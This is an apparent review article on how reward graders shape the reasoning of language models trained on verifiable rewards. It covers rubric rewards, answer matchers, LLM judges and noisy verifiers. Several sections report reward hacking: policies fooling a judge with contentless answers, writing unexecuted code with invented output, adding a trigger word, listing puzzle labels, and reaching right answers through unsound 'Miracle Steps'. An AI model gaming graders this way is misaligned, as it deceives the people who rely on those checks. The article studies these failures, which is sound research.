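| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
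| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Every row used the same reward, but the policies differed in the reasoning they could already produce when training on that reward began. This fits DeepSeek's decision to start R1's training with readable solutions.

The second remedy needs no expert solutions. It adds causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, with the same weight as the answer. Rewarding either measure raised it and usually raised the other too, while accuracy stayed about the same. On tasks the model had almost never gotten right, the extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy.

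A policy can learn to exploit a measure used as a reward. The simplest way to raise sufficiency would be to repeat the question in the reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the text after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. They describe no similar safeguard for causal importance, which a policy could raise by leaving its answer undecided until the last line, without reasoning any better.

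### Evidence from inside a model

More recent evidence comes from a model's internal activity. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, from different points in its training on right answers. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions to school word problems, such as by adding 3 to a number, and let the model continue. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity.

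The probe detected mistakes about equally well in early and late versions of the model, which suggests that training didn't give the model a clearer internal representation of them. Given one example with a mistake and one without, the probe ranked them correctly between 79.8% and 84.0% of the time across the 13 versions, a range smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Results for two other kinds of mistake were equally flat. The same method did find a change at the token where the model gives its answer. A probe could distinguish early versions from late ones there with a score of 93%, but at the reasoning steps it did little better than chance.

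Bangera and Gupta take this as support for the reweighting view, which holds that training changes which answer the model ranks first but not its grasp of the reasoning. Their figures fit one part of that view poorly. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas it shrank for Yue and colleagues. The test had only 128 problems, so the rise amounts to three problems. This is weak evidence that the model could solve more problems after training, and somewhat better evidence against a large loss.

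The study covers one small model and one kind of task, school arithmetic, and the model's single-attempt accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, which left little improvement to explain. A probe can also show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The earliest version measured had already had 200 steps of this training. Wen and colleagues saw sound reasoning improve on test problems within the first 20 steps of their own run. The two runs used different models and step sizes, but a change that early would have been over before Bangera and Gupta took their first measurement.

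## Right answers from unsound solutions

Bangera and Gupta planted mistakes in a model's work, but Youliang Yuan, Qiuyang Mang and colleagues studied mistakes a model made on its own while reaching right answers. They trained the same base model once with an answer matcher and once with rubrics, so their paper, *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, is the most direct comparison of the two graders. It first appeared in October 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it in July 2026.

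### Six kinds of false positive

The researchers used answer matching to train Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The trained model wrote four solutions to each of 170 problems from a 2023 American high-school contest, the 2024 AIME, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the solutions and drafted a list of ways faulty work had still led to a right answer. Four people with training in advanced mathematics then classified the solutions by hand and revised the list.

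| Kind of false positive | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero; in fact x = 2 | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true in the case that matters | 18 |
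| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle Steps | After some confused lines, states the correct x = 1003 | 21 |

A Miracle Step is a jump to a correct result without a derivation. In one example, the model's equation gives x = −827, but the next line states the correct value, x = 73. Solution C to the divisibility problem contains the same kind of jump.

One solution can contain several of these faults. After two failed attempts at a problem about unknown functions, the model suddenly wrote the correct answer, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. It checked only n = 1 before declaring that the answer held for every n. It also calculated f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, but this error didn't change the answer.

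The six kinds aren't equally serious. A student might lose one mark for forgetting to say that x isn't zero, which falls under the most common kind in the table. A Miracle Step, however, leaves the reader with no argument. The study's false positive rates include both.

### Recalled answers

Yuan and colleagues suspected that a model making a Miracle Step remembers the answer but can't construct an argument for it. To test this, they had the model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers, using a search that extends many candidates in parallel and keeps the most likely. The right answer was among the 64 for between 33% and 73% of the samples, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of the problems that had led to Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for other false positives.

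They call the link to memorisation correlational because the problems might be easy, or their answers easy to guess or approximate. A model could also include the right answer in a list of 64 candidates without having seen the problem. On the AIME, 64 different random numbers would include it only 6.4% of the time, but many answers in the other benchmarks are small whole numbers, which are easier to guess. The hand-labelled sample had only 21 Miracle Steps, too few to make a 20-point gap conclusive.

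Cutting the reasoning short, as Yu and colleagues did, would show whether the lines before a Miracle Step contribute anything, but not whether the model memorised the answer or quickly calculated it internally. Changing the numbers in the problem might show which, because a memorised answer would then be wrong.

### From rubrics to a reward model

For training, the researchers sampled 10,000 problems from an open collection and discarded those that Gemini got wrong, which left about 9,000. Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for each remaining problem, with criteria aimed at the six faults. For instance, a solution has to show that the conditions for its operations hold and link each step explicitly to the next.

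The instructions forbid both criteria tied to one method and vague terms such as "rigor". They include a sample rubric for proving that four points form a square. It gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for proving the properties the strategy needs, and 3 for drawing the conclusion. A student who proves only that the four sides are equal can't get full marks, because the shape might be a rhombus that isn't a square.

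The researchers then trained a smaller grader, the rubric reward model, to apply the rubrics during training. It also started from Qwen3-4B-Base. Gemini scored a large set of solutions from 0 to 10, and the small model learned to reproduce those scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R=1-\frac{|s_{\text{pred}}-s_{\text{target}}|}{10}$$

Predicting 7 where Gemini gave 9 earns 0.8. In a manual check of 1,320 of Gemini's scores, only 19 were too high or too low.

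The finished grader was far from perfect at spotting unsound solutions. With any score below full marks counted as a warning, its F1 score was 0.69. F1 combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of unsound solutions caught. A Qwen model of the same size that had only a description of the six faults scored 0.55, and an existing model that grades individual steps scored 0.38. The comparison favors the rubric model because only it had learned from Gemini's scores. The rubric model's scores were still informative. Of the solutions it gave 0, 98.2% were unsound, but so were 17.6% of those it gave full marks, a score of 10.

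### Training with each grader

Both training runs used PPO, an algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. Each run lasted 200 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. The runs differed only in the reward, which was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one in the first run, and the rubric score divided by ten in the second.

The researchers used two measures. Standard Pass@N, like pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of N solutions has the right answer. Verified Pass@N also requires Gemini to accept that solution's reasoning as sound, much like Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K. The results below are for the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts per problem.

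| Measure | Answer matching | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Pass@1024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified Pass@1024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |

The contest has 30 problems, so the verified scores correspond to about 8 and 19 problems. The rubric-trained model also did better on the other three benchmarks, and an 8-billion-parameter version showed the same trends.

The standard score on the AIME also rose, by 26 points, so much of the gain came with right answers to more problems. But the standard score means little by itself at this many attempts, because the answer-matched model did worse than random guessing would.

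Even the verified score credits some unsound solutions. In a hand-checked sample, Gemini accepted about 3% of the solutions that people judged unsound. At that rate, if a model reached the right answer to a problem 50 times, always by unsound reasoning, there would be about a 78% chance that Gemini accepted at least one of those solutions. Almost all of the errors in the sample were on solutions by the answer-matched model, so they don't explain the rubric's advantage.

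Yue and colleagues found that answer matching can make a model lose solutions it could previously produce, which is a better explanation for part of the gap. The comparison here uses two trained models, so it doesn't separate what the rubric added from what answer matching removed.

Gemini also sorted the remaining false positives by type. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Yuan and colleagues attribute that increase to more detailed solutions, which have more places for minor mistakes.

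One problem supports their reading. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The answer-matched model treated each of the three movements as a whole application, so it undid the process twice instead of six times. It still got the right answer, because the process takes (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), and applying it twice returns every point to its starting place. The rubric-trained model worked this out and correctly concluded that six applications change nothing, but then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary final check. Both solutions count as false positives, even though the rubric-trained model's derivation was sound.

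The longer solutions could also be a sign of reward hacking. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that a model can raise its rubric score through visible self-correction and checking without improving its answers. Yuan and colleagues reply that longer solutions were less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24). This doesn't rule out reward hacking, because hard problems tend to produce both long solutions and failures. A more relevant test would compare solutions to the same problem to see whether the training reward rises with length when the quality doesn't.

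Their rubric reward did not separately check the final answer, which is risky. *H²R* (2026) combined a reasoning score with an answer check and gave no reward to solutions with a wrong answer. When the researchers replaced this rule with a weighted sum, accuracy fell from 45.7% to 39.1%, and 34.2% of wrong responses got high reasoning scores. The reasoning score in *H²R* measured how well-structured a solution looked more than whether it was valid, so omitting the answer check might be less risky with a stricter rubric.

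### What human readers found

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the grader, and verified the final solutions. If it was more likely to approve solutions in the style its rubrics encouraged, the reported gains would be inflated. To check for this, people read solutions with right answers from a sample containing four solutions per problem from each of the two models.

| | Answer matching | Rubric |
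|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 403 | 457 |
| Sound, according to people | 251 | 304 |
| Unsound, according to people | 152 | 153 |
| Unsound, according to Gemini | 185 | 204 |

Gemini's judgments show no sign of bias toward the rubric-trained model. They matched the human readers' judgments about equally often for both models, 87.9% of the time for the answer-matched model and 88.4% for the rubric-trained one. Gemini accepted 8 unsound solutions from the answer-matched model and 1 from the rubric-trained model.

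However, Gemini was too strict with both. Of the 388 solutions it flagged as unsound, people judged 93 (nearly a quarter) to be sound. Yuan and colleagues conclude that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations because its precision was 98.1%, but that figure is the share of solutions accepted by Gemini that people also accepted, so it doesn't measure how often Gemini's accusations were wrong.

The human labels also show a smaller effect from the rubric. Rubric training clearly increased the number of sound solutions, by about a fifth, but the number of unsound right answers didn't fall. The unsound share of right answers dropped from 38% to 33%, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample this size. The evidence that the rubric reduced unsound work therefore depends on Gemini's counts by kind.

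Those counts left out false positives to which Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, because the rubric couldn't have corrected them. Leaving them out probably makes the rubric-trained model look better than it is, since that model had learned to earn high rubric scores. The effect should be smallest for Miracle Steps, because a solution without a derivation would rarely get full marks. The fall in Miracle Steps from 175 to 50 is therefore more convincing than the decline in milder faults.

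### Rubrics or a better judge

No training run used Gemini's judgments without rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rubrics caused the improvement or whether any grader trained on Gemini's judgments would have worked as well. Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation but argue that rubrics make judging easier, because the judge compares a solution with explicit criteria. People can also inspect and correct the criteria, and a different judge can apply them later.

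The researchers say the missing comparison would have cost too much, because scoring every step of about ten twenty-step solutions would take 200 calls to Gemini per problem. But Gemini could have scored whole solutions instead. It had already done so with the rubrics to create the training data, and doing so again without them would have cost about the same.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Soochow University and ByteDance, comes closest to this comparison. Its grader is given the reference answer but no problem-specific rubric, and is used to find the first faulty paragraph in a solution. A solution scores 1 if the answer is right and the reasoning is sound, 0 if the answer is right but the reasoning is faulty, and −1 if the answer is wrong.

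Under GRPO, the effect of the middle reward depends on the other solutions in the group. If a group of eight rollouts has one sound solution, two right answers from faulty solutions and five wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.5 and the right answers from faulty solutions have an advantage of +0.71. If the group has five sound solutions, two right answers from faulty solutions and one wrong answer, the mean is +0.5 and their advantage is −0.71. Training therefore encourages right answers from faulty solutions while the policy is weak and discourages them once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. Ding and colleagues chose this design because they found that faulty solutions help a policy early in training and hold it back later.

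They also found that throughout training with answer matching alone, about 30% of right answers had faulty reasoning, even as accuracy improved. This conflicts with the results of Wen and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that sound reasoning should become more common, as it did in their experiments. The two studies used different models and judges, and the kinds of fault could have changed even though the share of faulty solutions stayed constant.

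For a model with 32 billion parameters, the new reward had these effects.

| Test | Accuracy | Right answers with faulty reasoning | Faulty, by human count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% to 42.4% | 15.5% to 7.1% | 4 to 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% to 33.5% | 10.9% to 1.7% | 1 to 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% to 53.1% | 45.7% to 42.0% | 10 to 7 of 20 |

The penalty made little difference on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing is easier. The judge that measured faulty reasoning had also labelled the grader's training data, and the human samples are too small to be decisive. Still, the results suggest that a grader can reduce faulty reasoning without problem-specific rubrics.

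The two studies also changed the reward differently. Ding and colleagues lowered it only for right answers with faulty solutions, while Yuan and colleagues also gave partial credit for good work that led to a wrong answer. Some of the larger gain in the rubric study may therefore come from the model learning more from failed attempts.

Scoring the reasoning doesn't always help. Ding and colleagues also tried a reward based on the proportion of steps that were correct before the first error. The model learned to write only high-confidence steps and omit the rest, which produced the kind of jump in reasoning that scoring the steps should prevent.

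### Leading models

Yuan and colleagues also tested the leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that their answer-matched model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. People found unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 right answers by GPT-5, 8 of 27 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 by Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 by o4-mini. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems, because the researchers chose the set for its traps. The short solutions by o4-mini were also hard to assess.

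One of the problems asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. A sound solution uses the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The three factors are therefore at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), which multiply to 32ab. The equation holds only if each factor equals its lower bound, which requires a = 1/2 and b = 1, so there is one pair. Claude found this pair by trial, tried some others that failed, and declared it the only one.

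In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied newer models on competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. They counted right answers that a model reached by guessing, recall or search instead of carrying out the step the problem was meant to test.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers reached by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
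| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

The problem persists in much stronger models and is far more common on harder problems. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems and 37.4% of all solutions to Humanity's Last Exam. In an expert-labelled sample, the panel of models used to detect shortcuts missed 39% of them and wrongly flagged 17% of legitimate solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, but false alarms could account for much of the total in models with low rates.

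Ren and colleagues' definition of a shortcut also includes some sound solutions. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until one set matched. They call this a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves the answer, and the solution would meet the definition of a sound process.

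The study trained no models, so it doesn't show whether answer matching caused the shortcuts, but it tested whether instructions could remove them. The strictest version told models to plan a derivation first and mark which steps they had guessed, and let them decline to answer. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Models declined 22.5% of the problems, so the instruction mostly led them to give no answer where they would have used a shortcut. On competition mathematics, however, a version that required models to show why their answer was necessary raised the share of right, shortcut-free answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could sometimes derive what they would otherwise have guessed.

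## Graders that accept wrong work or reject right work

The unsound solutions that Yuan, Mang and colleagues studied all had the right final answer, so an answer matcher that credited them had at least compared the answers correctly. Graders get the comparison wrong too. They reject right answers in an unexpected form, and they accept wrong answers, programs or rules that happen to pass an incomplete check. (Most of the research calls these graders "verifiers".)

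### How a program compares two answers

A rule-based answer matcher looks for the final answer, usually in a box or after a fixed phrase. It then removes spaces and typesetting commands, and the better programs convert what is left into a mathematical expression. The matcher compares the result with the reference answer, either character by character or with algebra software that tests whether the two expressions are equal.

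A grader that uses algebra to compare answers can match 0.5 with one half, but it can miss other equivalent pairs. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In one, the reference answer is the angle π/4 and the model answers 45°. The angles are equal, but a program that drops the degree sign will compare 45 with 0.785. The other problem asks for the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The reference uses textbook notation for the number of ways to choose 4 corners out of n, and the model writes n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. These are also equal, but the program can match them only if it can interpret the notation. Units cause similar trouble, since "3 hours" and "180 minutes" contain different numbers.

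Huang and colleagues tested three widely used matchers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. They measured precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that were accepted. Precision was at least 0.98 in every case, so the matchers rarely accepted a wrong answer, but recall was much less reliable.

| Matcher | Recall on four mathematics datasets | Recall on a varied dataset |
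|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly string matching) | 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Hugging Face | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.86 to 0.95 | 0.58 |

WebInstruct-Verified is a varied dataset that includes subjects such as physics and finance. On its questions, the best of the three grading programs rejected 42% of the right answers. The programs also rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, because those models solve more of the problems whose answers are complicated to write down.

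### What rejected answers cost

Some false negatives do little harm. Suppose a policy writes four solutions to the angle problem, of which two end in π/4, one in 45° and one in 30°. The matcher gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, so 45° has an advantage of −1, the same as the wrong answer, and the policy learns to answer in radians. The polygon problem is worse because, if every right solution ends in the product and the matcher accepts only the textbook notation, all the grades are 0 and the group contributes nothing to training.

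In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often a common matcher's rejections were wrong. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer a collection of over 250,000 problems, and the matcher rejected 226,000 of its answers. Two LLM judges agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were right. That is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract makes it sound like a share of all answers. A manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

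Early in training, the matcher marked every answer wrong on 50% of the problems, while the judges did so on 35%. So for about 15% of the problems, the policy had succeeded at least once and learned nothing from it. This loses a strong training signal, because when one rollout in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, the highest possible in a group of that size.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is TinyV, a small LLM judge with 1.5 billion parameters that checks an answer only after the matcher has rejected it. It added about 6% overhead to training. On 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to check, accuracy after training rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On three ordinary benchmarks, the same model's accuracy changed by −1.2 to +1.0 points. I expect the usual benefit to be closer to the smaller figures, because the training problems were already known to produce false negatives. However,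 Xu and colleagues scored the ordinary benchmarks with the original matcher, which would miss any improvement on answers it can't parse.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes errors in comparing answers as often "fixable engineering issues" and distinguishes them from errors in the reference answers. Each kind of mismatch is probably fixable, but Xu and colleagues needed 31 subcategories to describe the ones they found, and the low recall on WebInstruct-Verified suggests that more varied questions produce more kinds of mismatch.

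More permissive rules also accept more wrong answers. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran two open-source mathematics checkers on 100 constructed answers, 60 of them wrong. One accepted 10 of the wrong answers. The stricter one accepted none, but could read only 76 of the 100 answers, against 90 for the first. Both accepted all 40 right answers, though the stricter one might have rejected some if the set had included more unusual formats.

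### LLM judges as the source of the reward

Huang and colleagues also trained models with an LLM judge as a second check, as in TinyV. The table gives each run's best accuracy. The first two columns show averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with one column for each of two training datasets. The third shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond after training on WebInstruct-Verified.

| Second reader | Mathematics, first dataset | Mathematics, second dataset | Science |
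|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Small general-purpose model | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Another specially trained judge | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The third row is surprising because fine-tuning had improved the judge by the usual test. On answers that the matcher had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 steps on the first dataset, the training reward jumped while the reward according to GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had learned to give certain answers that this judge accepted despite their having no mathematical content, and it had largely stopped solving the problems. On the science questions, the policy finished slightly below the untrained model, which scored 36.4.

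Huang and colleagues lean towards the view that fine-tuning makes judges easier to fool, but the judge in the last row was also fine-tuned, and no run exploited it. Testing the judges beforehand wouldn't have shown which one was safe. When the researchers wrote deliberately meaningless or manipulative answers, these fooled the general-purpose model and the other fine-tuned judge fairly often too. The researchers suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to find the general-purpose model's weaknesses. If so, a stronger policy might find them.

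Larger judges were harder to fool on average, but not reliably so. A judge that gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning did better. In a separate training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues think that writing out reasoning gives a manipulative answer more chances to mislead the judge. That is plausible, but one run with one such judge is weak evidence for preferring judges of this kind in general.

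### Rules about trains

Some graders have no reference answer and instead check whether the work has the right effects. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles graded this way. A model reads descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to find the rule behind the labels. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

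The obvious check applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels. But an answer that just lists the labels, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound", also passes. Helff and colleagues wrote a second check that renames the trains and their cars before applying the rule. The red-car rule still works after renaming, but the list fails because there is no longer a train 0.

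They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. Each column below covers 250 puzzles.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles properly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
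| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |

Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the puzzles and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5-nano produced about three-quarters of them, but the other models showed the same pattern. Some shortcuts were plain lists, and others were lists disguised as rules, such as defining an eastbound train as one that contains this particular car, or that one, and so on.

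With more reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini's total number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 83 (84 in the paper's text), and the share of hard puzzles it properly solved rose from 8% to 44%. At high effort, it used shortcuts on about a third of the hard puzzles it passed under the first check.

None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR took a shortcut. This suggests that RLVR may encourage shortcuts, but their classification of OpenAI's models is only presumed, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR training, took 13 shortcuts.

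The better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these puzzles for about 500 steps, using the weak check as the reward for one and the renaming check for the other. In the copy trained on the weak check, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak-check score kept rising while the renaming-check score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the copy trained on the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

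This is very direct evidence that a grader taught a shortcut, even with only one run per check. It is less clear that the second model learned to find general rules. A rule that lists the colour and length of every car in each eastbound train would still pass after the renaming, though it captures no pattern. The gap between the two checks couldn't reveal such a rule.

### Weak software tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a similar comparison in programming and found almost no harm. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A related project has written about a hundred extra tests per problem. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward, five times with each. Each run used 250 problems and 400 steps, and Zhang chose the main analysis in advance.

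On 292 problems kept out of training, the model rewarded by the strong tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the model rewarded by the weak tests. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. Yet in the main model's runs, the weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests.

Failing the extra tests doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because the tests themselves have faults. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that failed and confirmed that 1,342 were wrong, or 47.57%, with an interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. Most of the others had failed because of a faulty test, an invalid input, a difference of convention or a time limit. The share was 68.84% under the first version of the audit rules and fell as Zhang allowed for more of these causes. The figure is exploratory, but the revisions all made the result less dramatic.

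The model doesn't appear to have learned to cheat. Wrong programs made up about the same share of rewarded work at the end of training as at the start, and all 55 confirmed wrong programs on the problem that produced the most were different. Untrained models also made the characteristic mistakes on most of the worst problems, so the weak tests seem to have accepted existing errors without teaching new ones. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. The share still didn't grow in longer runs of 800 steps, although for one of the two models the comparison was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

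The gap of 0.20 points offers limited reassurance because both versions improved by only about 2 points on the held-out problems. At its upper bound of 0.75 points, the gap would be more than a third of that improvement. The experiment rules out serious damage, but in a setting where the models learned little.

### One shortcut or many separate errors

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different quantities. Helff and colleagues report a gap between two scores on training puzzles. The nearest equivalent in Zhang's study is the 8.37-point advantage in training reward under the weak tests, rather than the 0.20-point difference on held-out problems. Even so, the gap in Helff's study appeared and kept growing, while the share of wrongly rewarded programs in Zhang's stayed flat.

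The most likely explanation, though neither study tests it, is that one shortcut worked on every puzzle. Listing the labels always passes the weak check, so each success makes the policy more likely to do it on the next puzzle. This effect is strongest on hard puzzles, where there may be no correct solutions to reward. If none of eight rollouts finds the rule and one lists the labels, that one gets an advantage of +2.65.

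In MBPP, the errors that weak tests miss differ from problem to problem. A program that mishandles negative numbers may pass three weak tests on one problem, but the same mistake doesn't help on a problem about reversing text. Zhang's policies were still rewarded for wrong programs on some problems. In 11.9% of the main model's groups with at least one program that passed the weak tests, every such program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to work that the stronger grader would have rejected. But these programs had no common habit that the reward could reinforce across problems.

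The studies also differ in model size and training length. Helff and colleagues used a model about five times as large, and saw nothing unusual for the first 250 steps. Perhaps a 1.5-billion-parameter model can't find a general trick in MBPP, or needs more than 800 steps to find one. Several studies of unreliable graders help separate these explanations.

### What random errors do

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a grader that makes its mistakes at random. The algebra is that of Wen and colleagues' proof, with right and wrong solutions in place of sound and unsound ones. If the grader accepts a share TPR of the right solutions and a share FPR of the wrong ones, their average advantages differ by

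$$\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

where $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of the grades. If half the rollouts are right, a perfect grader separates right from wrong by 2. One that errs 20% of the time in both directions has a $J$ of 0.6 and separates them by 1.2. The theory predicts that training still reaches the same end point, only more slowly, as long as $J$ is positive. If $J$ is negative, wrong solutions take over.

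Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of wrong grades by training an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP. In their main experiment they sometimes reversed all the test results for a whole group of rollouts. Doing this with probability $p$ multiplies the average advantage by $(1-2p)$, which leaves 60% of it at $p=0.2$. At error rates up to 20%, the average score was within a point of the score with accurate grades, and at 30% it was within about 2 points. It dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the small differences at the lower error rates (at 20% the loss could be as much as 2.9 points), but training had raised the score by about 40 points, so most of the benefit clearly remained.

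However, random errors are a poor model of either experiment. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, whereas a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. They also replaced the tests with an LLM judge, whose errors aren't random. The best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These were single runs, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and the kinds of errors they made.

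$J$ can't explain the difference between the two experiments either. The weak check on the train puzzles accepts every right rule and rejects nearly all ordinary wrong ones, so its $J$ starts close to 1 and falls only once the policy starts listing labels. Rad and colleagues let error rates change during training, but their formula doesn't predict when a policy will change them.

### What systematic errors do

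In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic errors in a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then used it to train models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. This study comes closest to testing the explanation above, because the researchers chose which wrong answers the grader would accept.

- When the grader rejected right answers in a common format, the policy dropped the format and more or less caught up.
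- When it accepted answers that were nearly right, almost every rollout earned the reward by about step 50. The policy stopped improving at a mediocre level.
- When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the policy began its solutions with that word, kept most of its arithmetic, and also levelled off too early.
- When the word was "python", the policy began to write code that nobody ran and to invent the output. Its true accuracy fell almost to zero.

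The last two graders had the same kind of flaw, but the damage depended on what else came with the rewarded word. The overall error rate was a poor predictor of damage. In another comparison, a grader that tolerated errors on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that tolerated them on both sides, and so made more mistakes, caused only a plateau. A plausible reason is that one-sided tolerance rewards the policy for aiming away from the right answer.

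These results support the idea that a shared shortcut does the damage. They are also evidence against the need for a large model, since the smaller model was barely larger than Zhang's. When the policy had essentially no way to exploit a pattern of false positives, the pattern only delayed training, which is closer to what happened on MBPP.

The mild effect of false negatives here seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that extra training didn't close the gap left by a strict matcher. I think the difference is whether the policy can switch to a format the grader accepts. If the matcher recognises none of the forms the policy would ever use for the answer, $J$ is zero for that problem, however good the grader is on average.

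Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a theory paper from September 2026, gives a more exact condition. It divides responses into right ones ($G$), wrong ones that the grader accepts ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, $\bar s$ is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that group more likely, and $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. In an idealised version of training, that share grows when

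$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0$$

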